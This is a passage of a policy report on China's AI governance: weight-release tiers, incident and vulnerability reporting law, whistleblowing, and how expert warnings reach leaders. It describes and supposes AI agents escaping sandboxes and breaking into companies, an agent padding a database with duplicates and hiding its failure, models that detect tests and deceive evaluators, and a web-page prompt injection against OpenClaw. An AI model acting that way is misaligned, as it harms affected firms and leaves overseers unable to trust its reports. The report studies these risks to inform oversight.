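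DeepSeek has already moved toward restricting the release of its model weights on its own. On December 3, 2026, it issued a policy on when it will release them, a year after the Future of Life Institute's panel faulted it for having no published safety framework. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

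| Capability in a given risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | DeepSeek can release them |
| Equal to or above that model | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines |

Under the policy, DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without the filters of its online service, which is sensible because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. SaferAI and others would also want to test models without the filters. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that permission to offer a model online does not automatically allow the company to publish its weights, and that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model.

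The lowest tier covers models less dangerous than an open model that another company has already released. DeepSeek can release these without further analysis. The reasoning is that they add little to the existing danger, but this lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others.

Withholding a dangerous model's weights could well prevent serious harm, but it would also limit outside testers to the company's online service, where they could not switch off the filters, hold the model constant or study its internals. DeepSeek could partly make up for this by giving groups such as Fangcun or Concordia supervised access to models whose weights it withholds, and the right to publish their findings. Z.AI's arrangement with its security partners for GLM-5.3 suggests that supervised access is practical.

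## Who must be told when a model misbehaves?

Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This duty depends on how much harm an incident has caused and very little on how a model behaved. A developer that catches its model deceiving testers before any harm has occurred therefore has no clear legal duty to tell anyone.

### Reporting an incident within hours

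The CAC issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures on September 11, 2025, effective November 1. They apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one in China. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, says this probably includes companies in every industry. AI developers and the delivery company whose agent padded the customer database are both network operators.

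The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's English translation, define an incident as any event that harms networks, information systems or data and has a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a technical fault or human action, among other things, so a company could not avoid reporting by arguing that an AI agent had acted on its own.

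The deadline depends on who runs the affected network, as Huld (2025), in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, explains.

| Who runs the network | First report | Onward report, if the incident is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | To the department that protects its sector and the police, within 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
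| Central government department or directly affiliated body | To the department's own cyberspace office, within 2 hours | To the national CAC, within 1 hour |
| Anyone else, including most AI developers | To the provincial CAC office, within 4 hours | To the national CAC, within 1 hour |

Lawyers disagree about when the reporting period starts. Huld and Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) count from when the incident occurs, while Zhong Lun counts from when it is detected. The difference matters for agents that hide their failures. If the delivery company had a duty to report the padded database and the period started when the incident occurred, the company would have missed the deadline weeks before anyone found the duplicates.

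The first report must describe the affected systems, the harm and the company's response. If the company can't yet explain the cause, it may add the explanation later, and it must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The required contents don't include a log of the agent's steps, though it would be hard to explain the cause without one. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but it is unclear whether these must include a record of what an agent did and why.

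### How much harm counts

Companies grade their own incidents on a four-level scale and must report only those in the top three levels. These are some of the thresholds Huld lists, and reaching any one of them is generally enough.

| Grade | People whose personal data leaks | Direct loss | People whose daily services fail | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely serious | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan | Over 10 million | Yes |
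| Serious | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan | Over 1 million | Yes |
| Relatively serious | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | Over 100,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary | Fewer | Less | Fewer | No |

The padded database is far below all of these thresholds. It holds 40,000 records, and none of them leaked. The direct loss would exceed 5 million yuan only if each of the 9,000 duplicates cost the delivery company more than 555 yuan. MIIT's trial emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology also uses four grades based on the extent of the harm.

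The Personal Information Protection Law could still apply. It requires companies to notify the authorities and the people affected when personal information leaks, changes or disappears. If the delivery company had deleted its old database after the transfer, 9,000 customers' records would be gone, and the company would probably have to report the loss. But the company doesn't know about the problem. The engineer who found it works for the model's developer, and her test involved no real customers.

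The incident measures refer to other laws for penalties. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a company that neglects its emergency response and reporting duties can get a warning and a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe, and the managers responsible may be fined up to 1 million yuan. The incident measures also call for heavier penalties when a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm.

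Companies that took precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may get a reduced penalty or none. But Huld warns that a report can prompt officials to investigate other possible violations, as happened to the fashion company Dior. A manager may therefore be tempted to grade an incident that is close to a threshold as just below it.

None of this requires a company to tell the public, and as Colville notes, the reports go only to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law directs officials to release warnings relevant to the public, so people outside the company generally learn of an incident when an official decides to tell them.

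### TC260's guide to AI emergencies

TC260 adapted these procedures to generative AI in a September 2025 practice guide. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the guide September 15, and TC260 released it a week later. Like TC260's other practice guides, the guide is voluntary.

The guide advises companies to set up response teams, hold drills and decide in advance how staff should escalate a problem. It also recommends monitoring a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts. A company can contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model. A developer that followed this advice would be more likely to notice misbehavior, and its engineers would know whom to tell.

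The guide's incident types are less helpful. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten, which *AI Safety in China #23* groups into content, data and cyberattacks. The content group covers harmful or illegal output, such as hacking instructions, and the cyberattack group covers attacks on the model, such as tampering. Neither really fits an agent that attacks another company on its own initiative. An agent that falsified records might come under data tampering, but the guide doesn't mention loss of control.

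Companies grade these incidents by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest grade includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. A model that lied to its testers would score low on all three measures, even if it could become dangerous after release.

MIIT is also promoting incident guidelines abroad. In August 2026, it submitted a draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), to the International Telecommunication Union. If the draft covered deceptive or disobedient models, it could give companies in many countries a common way to record such behavior.

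### The rules on software vulnerabilities

In July 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarizes the duties they impose.

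A company that learns of a flaw in its product must check it immediately, repair it promptly and report it to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days. It must also tell users if they need to do something, such as install an update. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the two-day deadline. These duties apply before anyone has exploited the flaw, so they are a better template for dealing with AI misbehavior than the incident rules.

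People who look for flaws in other companies' products face several restrictions:

- They may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it, unless they first assess it with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.
- They may not publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are using.
- They may not deliberately exaggerate the danger.
- They may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's provider.
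- During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish.

Some of this is ordinary good practice, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. An expert quoted in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* said the rules include parts of responsible disclosure, but called them sweeping and noted that they are backed by the threat of law enforcement.

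The overseas restriction could complicate cooperation on AI safety. If a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory found a serious flaw in Inspect, the British testing software the lab uses, she could presumably tell the British institute, because it provides the software. But she could not warn the American institute until the flaw was public.

A model's tendency to lie is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, because nobody has to exploit it. When an agent escapes from a sandbox through a software flaw, the rules require the software's provider to report the flaw, but they don't require anyone to report the agent.

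### What the revised Cybersecurity Law adds

Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), these were the first changes since the law's adoption in 2016. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision.

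The state is responsible for all of these tasks. *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the article creates no binding obligations for developers and serves mainly as a policy signal. Officials could still cite it when writing more specific rules.

Article 24 may be more useful to someone trying to get a warning through. It requires providers of network products and services to act immediately when they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", and to promptly inform users and the authorities. It sets no minimum amount of harm, and "other risks" could include an agent that falsifies reports. A company that ignores the duty can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or if harm follows.

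It is unclear whether officials would apply this article to a model's behavior. Companies must report "in accordance with regulations", and the most detailed regulations concern vulnerabilities. The article also seems to cover only products and services already on offer, which would leave out a model still in the laboratory.

### Three cases

Suppose a Chinese developer has three different problems with its models.

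In the first case, an agent leaves its sandbox during a test, breaks into an online retailer and copies the personal data of 1.2 million customers. The retailer must report within four hours, because the leak affects more than a million people. The retailer and the developer must each tell the police if they suspect a crime.

The developer's duty to report to the CAC is less certain, because Huld describes it as covering incidents that involve a company's own business, and here the damage is in another company's network. This gap is serious because the retailer may see only an intrusion, and the police could spend weeks looking for a human attacker unless the developer says that a model was responsible.

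In the second case, an agent in training brings down the developer's internal systems, as DeepSeek's agents did, and they stay down for a day. The developer must report the incident within four hours if the damage comes to 6 million yuan, but at 3 million yuan the incident is ordinary and the developer need not tell anyone.

In the third case, evaluators discover before launch that a model recognizes tests and hides what it has done. No system has failed and no data has leaked, so there is no incident to report, and there is no vulnerability in the usual sense. The developer could release the model the next week without telling any official what its evaluators found.

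| Case | Incident measures | Vulnerability rules | Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches an outside company | Retailer must report; developer's duty unclear | Cover only a software flaw the agent used | Unclear |
| Agent disables an internal system | Developer must report if the loss exceeds 5 million yuan | Cover only a software flaw the agent used | Probably no duty |
| Model deceives its evaluators before launch | No duty | No duty | Probably no duty |
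| Evaluators find the same deception after launch | No duty | No duty | Possible duty, as an "other risk" |

The law is therefore weakest before a deceptive model has harmed anyone, when a warning would be most useful. The CAC could close part of this gap by declaring serious deception in tests a reportable risk under Article 24, with the same two-day deadline as for vulnerabilities. Covering models not yet on offer would probably require a new rule.

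### Three agencies warn about OpenClaw

Chinese agencies have shown they can warn the public about a risky AI agent. *AI Safety in China* describes how the authorities responded when OpenClaw, a foreign-made agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

MIIT's National Vulnerability Database gave the first warning on February 5, reporting "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned of malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities, and said the agent might misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

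These warnings reached far beyond security specialists. Posts about the manual received more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. CNCERT followed up with separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The industry alliance that CAICT manages began testing cloud services that host the agent. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and provided a fix.

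In this case, the state completed all four steps from detection to action within a few months, without needing a new law or waiting for a disaster. More than a month passed between the first two warnings, but that is still fast compared with writing a standard.

OpenClaw was a relatively easy case, however. Anyone could install and examine it, and the warnings were mostly about attackers and leaks. CNCERT's point about misunderstood instructions came closest to model misbehavior, but misunderstanding an instruction is different from hiding a failure. The agencies also had no Chinese developer's launch to protect.

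The next prominent warning also concerned a foreign product. In July 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported that MIIT had warned through its database of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The warning had a factual basis, since Anthropic had acknowledged embedding tracking code to stop others from copying its models, but it also suited Beijing in its dispute with Washington. Neither case shows whether the agencies would warn the public as openly about an agent from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

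### Z.AI withdraws its public list

Z.ai's experience shows how the vulnerability rules can affect a company that wants to publish flaws. It launched its public list of them, the Z.ai Security Disclosure Ledger, together with GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Z.AI said the list contained only vulnerabilities already public, according to Colville. The company later removed the list from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville concludes that even when Chinese laboratories want to disclose information, the government controls the channels.

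It is unclear whether an official ordered the removal or Z.AI acted out of caution. The company had reason to be careful, because the rules restrict publication of a flaw until the provider has acted, and a flaw can still be unrepaired after it becomes public. The operators of a state database can also contact the affected providers and coordinate repairs.

The list covered flaws that a model had found in other people's software, so removing it did not hide any misbehavior by GLM-5.3. But outsiders could use the list to check Z.AI's claims about the model's ability to find flaws, and that ability was the reason its release was delayed. Outsiders now have to rely more on what the operators of the state databases choose to publish and on whether they credit the model.

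### What protects someone who reports a danger?

Suppose the engineer's manager refuses to pass on her finding. Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity to the CAC, the telecommunications regulator, the police or another relevant department. A department that receives a report outside its responsibilities must pass it to the right one, so she would not have to work out which ministry was in charge.

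The department must also keep information about her confidential and protect her "lawful rights and interests". The CAC takes incident reports through a hotline, 12387, and the incident measures encourage individuals to report major incidents. Officials may not disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, which should make it somewhat less risky to show them a company's log.

These protections have limits. A false report in a test may not count as an act endangering cybersecurity, and it clearly isn't one of the "major incidents". Article 15 doesn't specify whether her employer may dismiss or demote her. Keeping her name secret would do little to protect her if only three people had access to the log. Colville writes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policies of their own.

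She would take a greater risk by going public. Article 28 requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities or intrusions to follow state rules. Violators can be fined up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, and officials can close their websites. A general account of a lying model might fall outside these rules, but she would have to judge that herself. Officials have also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offense.

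An academic who studies public models doesn't have to worry about an employer's launch, but the ban on deliberately exaggerating dangers could still be a problem. Early warnings about AI are often uncertain, and a researcher who wrongly warned that a flaw might let an agent escape would need officials to accept that it was an honest mistake. The ban covers only vulnerabilities, but it may well make researchers cautious about related subjects.

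The law has not stopped such researchers from publishing unflattering findings about named Chinese models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fangcun AI have both done. But those models were already public, so neither group had to reveal a developer's internal records. The engineer would have to reveal such records, and she has the least clear protection.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

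A misbehaving agent could also attack a company in another country. In September 2026, after Xi and Trump met, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It is unclear whether either government has used it. In mid-October, Concordia AI was still asking what would come next in the two countries' talks.

The channel will be useful only if officials learn of incidents in time to pass on a warning. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American company, the victim would normally have no reason to report to the CAC. The CAC would have to hear from the developer, whose duty to report is unclear when the damage is in someone else's network. Beijing could make the channel more reliable by requiring developers to report any breach of an outside system by their agents, however small the loss.

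## Do expert warnings reach China's leaders and change policy?

Experts with official backing reach China's leaders, and since 2025 Xi Jinping has spoken about AI risk in language close to theirs. It is harder to show that the experts caused this change, because foreign incidents and the progress of Chinese models could also explain it. The warnings known to have reached top leaders are general. There is no publicly known case of an official stopping a particular Chinese model after an expert reported that it had misbehaved.

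### Four routes to the leadership

Academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China, as Singer and colleagues explain, and many advise senior leaders. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, is the clearest example among the experts worried about frontier risk. His advice isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how often he raises loss of control or how officials respond.

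The Politburo also holds a study session roughly every six weeks, at which one or more outside experts lecture on a topic and Xi gives a speech. On April 25, 2025, the topic was AI for the first time since 2018. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina that these sessions let experts inform senior leaders, but also let Xi signal his preferences to the bureaucracy. A lecture may therefore explain a policy that leaders have already chosen.

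Ministry think tanks can use the same route. On January 30, 2026, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT lectured the Politburo on future industries and offered recommendations, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Six months earlier, he had warned publicly that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The official summary gives no details of his lecture, so it is unclear whether he repeated the warning.

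Experts in drafting groups have less contact with leaders but more influence over policy text. CNCERT brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the 2025 edition of TC260's safety framework, as Geopolitechs reports. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory then explained the framework in a commentary on the CAC's website and called its emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. The CAC also organizes the World Internet Conference, for which Zeng Yi co-led a report that covers loss of control, according to AI Safety in China.

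These experts have access that a foreign critic or an unknown engineer lacks, but so do the companies they might warn about. In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, its founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said that some influential companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies (*Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article in The Star, 2026).

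The article also describes a major change to the 2023 rules on generative AI. Officials first wanted all training data to comply with the state's information controls, which would have set developers back by months. In the final version, they applied the controls to output available to the public. There is no comparable public evidence of experts on frontier risk changing a binding rule.

### From the 2023 statements to the Politburo

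Several Chinese scientists publicly warned of extinction risk in May 2023, and China took part in the Bletchley summit that November. In July 2024 the Party called for AI safety oversight. At the April 2025 study session, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The wording of that speech is some of the best evidence of expert influence. ChinaTalk found it much more specific than earlier policy statements and close to documents that CnAISDA had presented in Paris ten weeks before. Those documents called for early warning of potentially catastrophic AI systems. Singer and colleagues also think the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership.

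The resemblance could have other causes. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese disaster management, and the Party had already grouped AI safety with disaster relief in 2024. CnAISDA's members work closely with the government and may have chosen words they knew officials liked. R1's success had also given leaders a new reason to pay attention to AI, regardless of what the scientists said.

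### Xi's two speeches in January 2026

Xi spoke about AI at the Central Party School on January 20, 2026, according to *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Star reports that he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control".

Ten days later, he told the Politburo to prepare for 技术失控 ("technological loss of control"). The speech covered future industries, including quantum technology and nuclear fusion, so the phrase was not only about AI.

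The official summary of the Politburo speech mentioned only "related risks". The stronger wording became public when the CCP Central Committee's journal *Qiushi* published the full text on June 1 (Li, 2026, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*). Outsiders can therefore underestimate the leadership's concern for months, and may wrongly conclude that a warning did not get through.

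Yu spoke just before Xi, so the phrase may have come from his lecture. But his institute, CAICT, had ranked loss of control as only a medium-low priority two months earlier. Either Yu went beyond CAICT's published position or the phrase came from somewhere else.

Xi did give officials a reason to listen to experts. He repeated an earlier warning that leaders who don't understand new technologies are like the blind men feeling an elephant. He also told them to keep departments from scattering their efforts by each issuing their own policies, a problem that AI safety oversight already has.

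### The May policy on agents

The May 2026 policy on agents from the CAC and two other agencies names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, users should also learn of an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). By that principle, the delivery company should have learned that its agent had decided to fill the gap with duplicates. But users can learn of such decisions only if the agent reports them honestly or its log records them accurately.

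Expert influence is quite plausible here, because technical bodies under the CAC had been working on agents for months. CNCERT warned about OpenClaw in March, and TC260 published its report on agent threats that spring. But OpenClaw's rapid spread would have given officials a practical reason to act even if no scientist had warned them about loss of control. It is unclear who proposed the phrase.

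### Xi's July speech in Shanghai

Xi went further at the World AI Conference on July 17. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI to remain "always under human control".

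The mention of loss of control seemed new to Rebecca Arcesati, who wrote about the speech in DigiChina. But The Star's report suggests Xi had expressed the idea in January, although the English phrase "spiral out of control" may translate different Chinese words.

One phrase in Xi's speech, "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), suggests that technical experts influenced his wording. TC260's 2025 framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, and "secondary" and "derivative" appear to translate the same Chinese word. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the terms from the framework or from people who worked on it. If so, the experts influenced how Xi described the danger, which is easier than persuading him that it was serious.

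Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a different explanation for the change in tone. When Chinese models lagged, leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As those models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 just before the conference, which fits this explanation.

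The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a less likely cause of the speech, because it became public soon after the conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

### Wang Lihong's warning in September

On September 1, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about sandbox escapes. Foreign incidents are a better explanation for this warning, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Kimi K3 had also escaped in August. A Chinese commentator translated by Sinocism described the OpenAI model as having escaped out of control (失控出逃) and urged readers to think seriously about AI safety.

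Experts may still have helped officials understand these incidents and see that something similar could happen in China. Scientists had been warning about loss of control for years, and a real attack probably made it much easier for officials to believe them.

### Growth usually comes first

Xi's warnings came while his government was pushing AI into every industry. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that the Party does not want AI rules so burdensome that they stall growth, because growth is so important to its legitimacy.

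Local officials have similar incentives. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who delayed a local company's launch to investigate a deceptive AI agent could do worse on jobs, growth and innovation, and would get little credit for preventing harm that nobody saw.

Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that much of the academic debate seemed to have limited influence on policymaking and that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin at the July 2026 conference that safety in practice still meant security and control of information. He expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support.

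Triolo, who attended the same conference, described Xi's remarks on safety as groundbreaking. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mainly describing what leaders say and what institutions study, while Graylin was describing what regulators enforce.

The government sometimes puts caution before growth. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed releasing chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

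### Reactions to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more moderate development of frontier AI. On September 13, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The next day, China Daily, also a state newspaper, described the three men's calls as "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering".

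Guo was milder on September 15. He acknowledged the American industry's remarks and called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). TC260 had released the latest edition of its safety framework the day before. Chinese officials were therefore willing to acknowledge much of the danger, but they rejected a remedy that might leave American companies ahead.

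Chinese experts probably have to word their warnings with this in mind. A professor can quote Xi in support when asking for better shutdown tests, but may sound like an ally of Anthropic when calling for a pause. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritize them differently.

It is also easier to warn about American models than Chinese ones. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. No official of his rank appears to have publicly said the same about a Chinese model.

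ChinaTalk says it is unclear how concerned Beijing actually is about AI and cybersecurity. It cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who argues that China won't take meaningful action on AI safety until it sees it as a domestic priority. Chan compares this to Chinese climate policy a decade ago.

### Warning about a risk or reporting a model

All the warnings traced so far were about general types of risk. An expert can warn the Politburo, without accusing anyone, that AI agents may escape human control. To warn about a specific model, the expert would have to report, for example, that a company's model hid its failures in 12 of 50 trials and should not go on sale next month. The expert would need the logs to support this, and the company would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

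The public record contains some specific findings, but official action has rarely followed when the product was Chinese.

| Product | How the problem came to light | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (foreign) | Chinese agencies and researchers examined it | Public warnings from three agencies |
| Claude Code (American) | MIIT's vulnerability database reported a backdoor | Public warning |
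| Xiaomi's assisted driving (Chinese) | A crash killed three university students in March 2025 | Regulators slowed approvals of self-driving technology |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | An American company tested it | None that named the model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese) | Shanghai AI Laboratory tested it with and without apparent monitoring | None known |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Chinese) | The private group Fangcun AI tested it | None known |

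The Xiaomi case shows that Chinese regulators will restrict a technology after a domestic product fails. But they acted after a public, fatal accident, and expert warnings are meant to prompt action before one. The OpenClaw case shows that agencies can act on early technical findings, at least when no Chinese developer's launch is at stake.

Publishing a finding also doesn't ensure that anyone with the power to act will see it. Lingua Sinica notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory released its 2025 risk report in English on the day Premier Li proposed a global AI organization. That was a good way to reach foreign researchers, but it isn't evidence that the CAC read the results for DeepSeek-R1. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand models from companies before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval.

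Specific reports may still be reaching officials in private. CAICT knows which models it rated as high-risk, and companies send their filing assessments to the CAC. An official could quietly tell a developer to fix a model, and neither would have much reason to announce it. If this has happened, there is no public sign of it. For example, no regulator is known to have delayed a launch because a model deceived its testers.

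The established routes are too slow and too general to help the engineer with the duplicate records, whose company's launch is three weeks away. If she persuaded Xue Lan that agents falsify their reports, he could raise the problem with the State Council, and a later standard might require developers to test for it.

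## What is lost without a free press and independent auditors?

Without a free press or independent auditors, bad news in China usually has to pass through people it might embarrass. The country's disease-reporting system failed in December 2019 even though its technology was good, which shows how serious this problem can be. But it can be overcome, since Chinese airlines have built a strong safety record under the same political system. A model that deceives its testers before release looks more like the disease case, because hardly anyone outside the developer can see the evidence.

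### Why a ruler might want reporters

An official who hides a failure may keep his job, at least for a while. His superiors know this, so they can't fully trust good news. A mayor who is hiding a disaster may send the same report as one whose city is doing well. Inspectors help, but they belong to the same hierarchy and have their own careers to protect. Outside reporters and auditors can give the ruler evidence that the mayor did not control.

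Political scientists and economists have turned this argument into formal models. In one, by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, a dictator with abundant natural resources is more likely to suppress the press and rely on secret police to control his officials. *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009) builds on their work to explain why China's rulers had allowed some investigative journalism while remaining firmly in power.

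His draft model has five steps:

1. The government limits how much bad news the media may report and sets a penalty for officials whose areas appear in it.
2. Officials decide whether to be honest or corrupt.
3. Each community does well or badly, depending partly on its official and partly on national conditions.
4. Reporters cover the communities that are doing badly until they reach the limit.
5. The government punishes the officials in those reports, and discontented communities decide whether to revolt.

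The limit protects the government by keeping people from learning how many others share their grievances. Suppose it allows reports on up to 10 percent of communities. If 8 percent are doing badly, all of them appear in the news. If 25 percent are, only two in five of them appear, and the public can tell only that the true figure is at least 10 percent. But the government doesn't learn the true figure either, and it can't identify all the officials responsible.

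Censorship also makes officials harder to deter. Suppose an official would gain 100 from corruption. Reporters would expose failures in his area 50 percent of the time if he were corrupt and 25 percent if he were honest, since things can go wrong under honest officials too. Corruption then adds 25 percentage points to his risk of exposure, so a penalty of 400 is just enough to keep him honest. If tighter censorship lowers the two chances to 10 and 5 percent, corruption adds only 5 points, and the penalty has to rise to 2,000. In reality, a penalty that large would give him a stronger reason to hide his failures, which officials in the model cannot do.

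*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) concludes that under some conditions an authoritarian regime does best to permit investigative reporting on lower-level officials and to adjust the amount as social tension changes. It also finds that the regime may restrict the media further when more information escapes its control, for example through the internet.

### How much room do Chinese reporters have?

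Good evidence supported this theory in the 1990s and 2000s. The state broadcaster CCTV began a prime-time program in 1994 that investigated corruption, and most investigative reports met objections only from the local governments they criticized. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai 2014) examined 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that propaganda officials had come to ban fewer reports and guide more of them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts 2013) found that criticism of the government was not the censors' main target.

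Journalists have since had less room for such reporting. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes a clampdown on economic journalism, including arrests of people who reported bad economic news. It also finds that state-owned enterprises and large private companies press the state to censor negative reports about them. In July 2026, after a dam breach in Guangxi and storms that left more than 26 people dead, censors deleted critical posts asking why the dam had failed a year after a costly safety upgrade, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China.

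AI developers are probably even harder to investigate than local governments. Lorentzen's strategy works only if critical reporting stays local, and frontier AI is a national project. A story about the delivery company's padded database might pass as a local business failure, but one about a leading developer that sold a dishonest agent could look like an attack on national policy, and the developer might have enough influence to get the story removed.

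### A system built to get around local officials

China tried to solve the same problem with a disease-reporting system that didn't rely on the press. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* describes the earlier system, in which counties mailed their monthly figures through city and provincial agencies until the mid-1980s. The figures took 30 to 40 days to reach the health ministry. Computers later helped, but the figures still had to pass through every level. When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, broke out in 2002, slow reporting and local leaders' reluctance to share bad news delayed the national response.

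The government then built a system that allowed hospitals to bypass those levels. A former deputy director of the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it cost 730 million yuan, in SCMP's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?* It went into use nationwide on January 1, 2004. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* reports that it covered every CDC office and 98 percent of medical institutions above the county level. When a hospital entered a patient's details into a computer, health authorities in Beijing could see them immediately. For serious diseases and those of unknown cause, hospitals also had to notify the designated agency by telephone or fax within two hours, according to *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China*.

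The designers also planned for diseases that had no name yet. Doctors could report "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause) if a patient met four criteria: a fever above 38°C, pneumonia visible on a scan, a low or normal white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of standard drugs.

The system helped China respond to several kinds of bird flu, and in November 2019 the CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. In July 2019, more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about an infected traveler arriving from abroad. Gao Fu, the director of the national CDC, said in spring 2019 that he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again.

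### What went wrong in Wuhan

Doctors and laboratories in Wuhan noticed the new coronavirus fairly quickly. The timeline below draws on Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) and on a New York Times investigation carried by the NZ Herald.

| Date | What people knew | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
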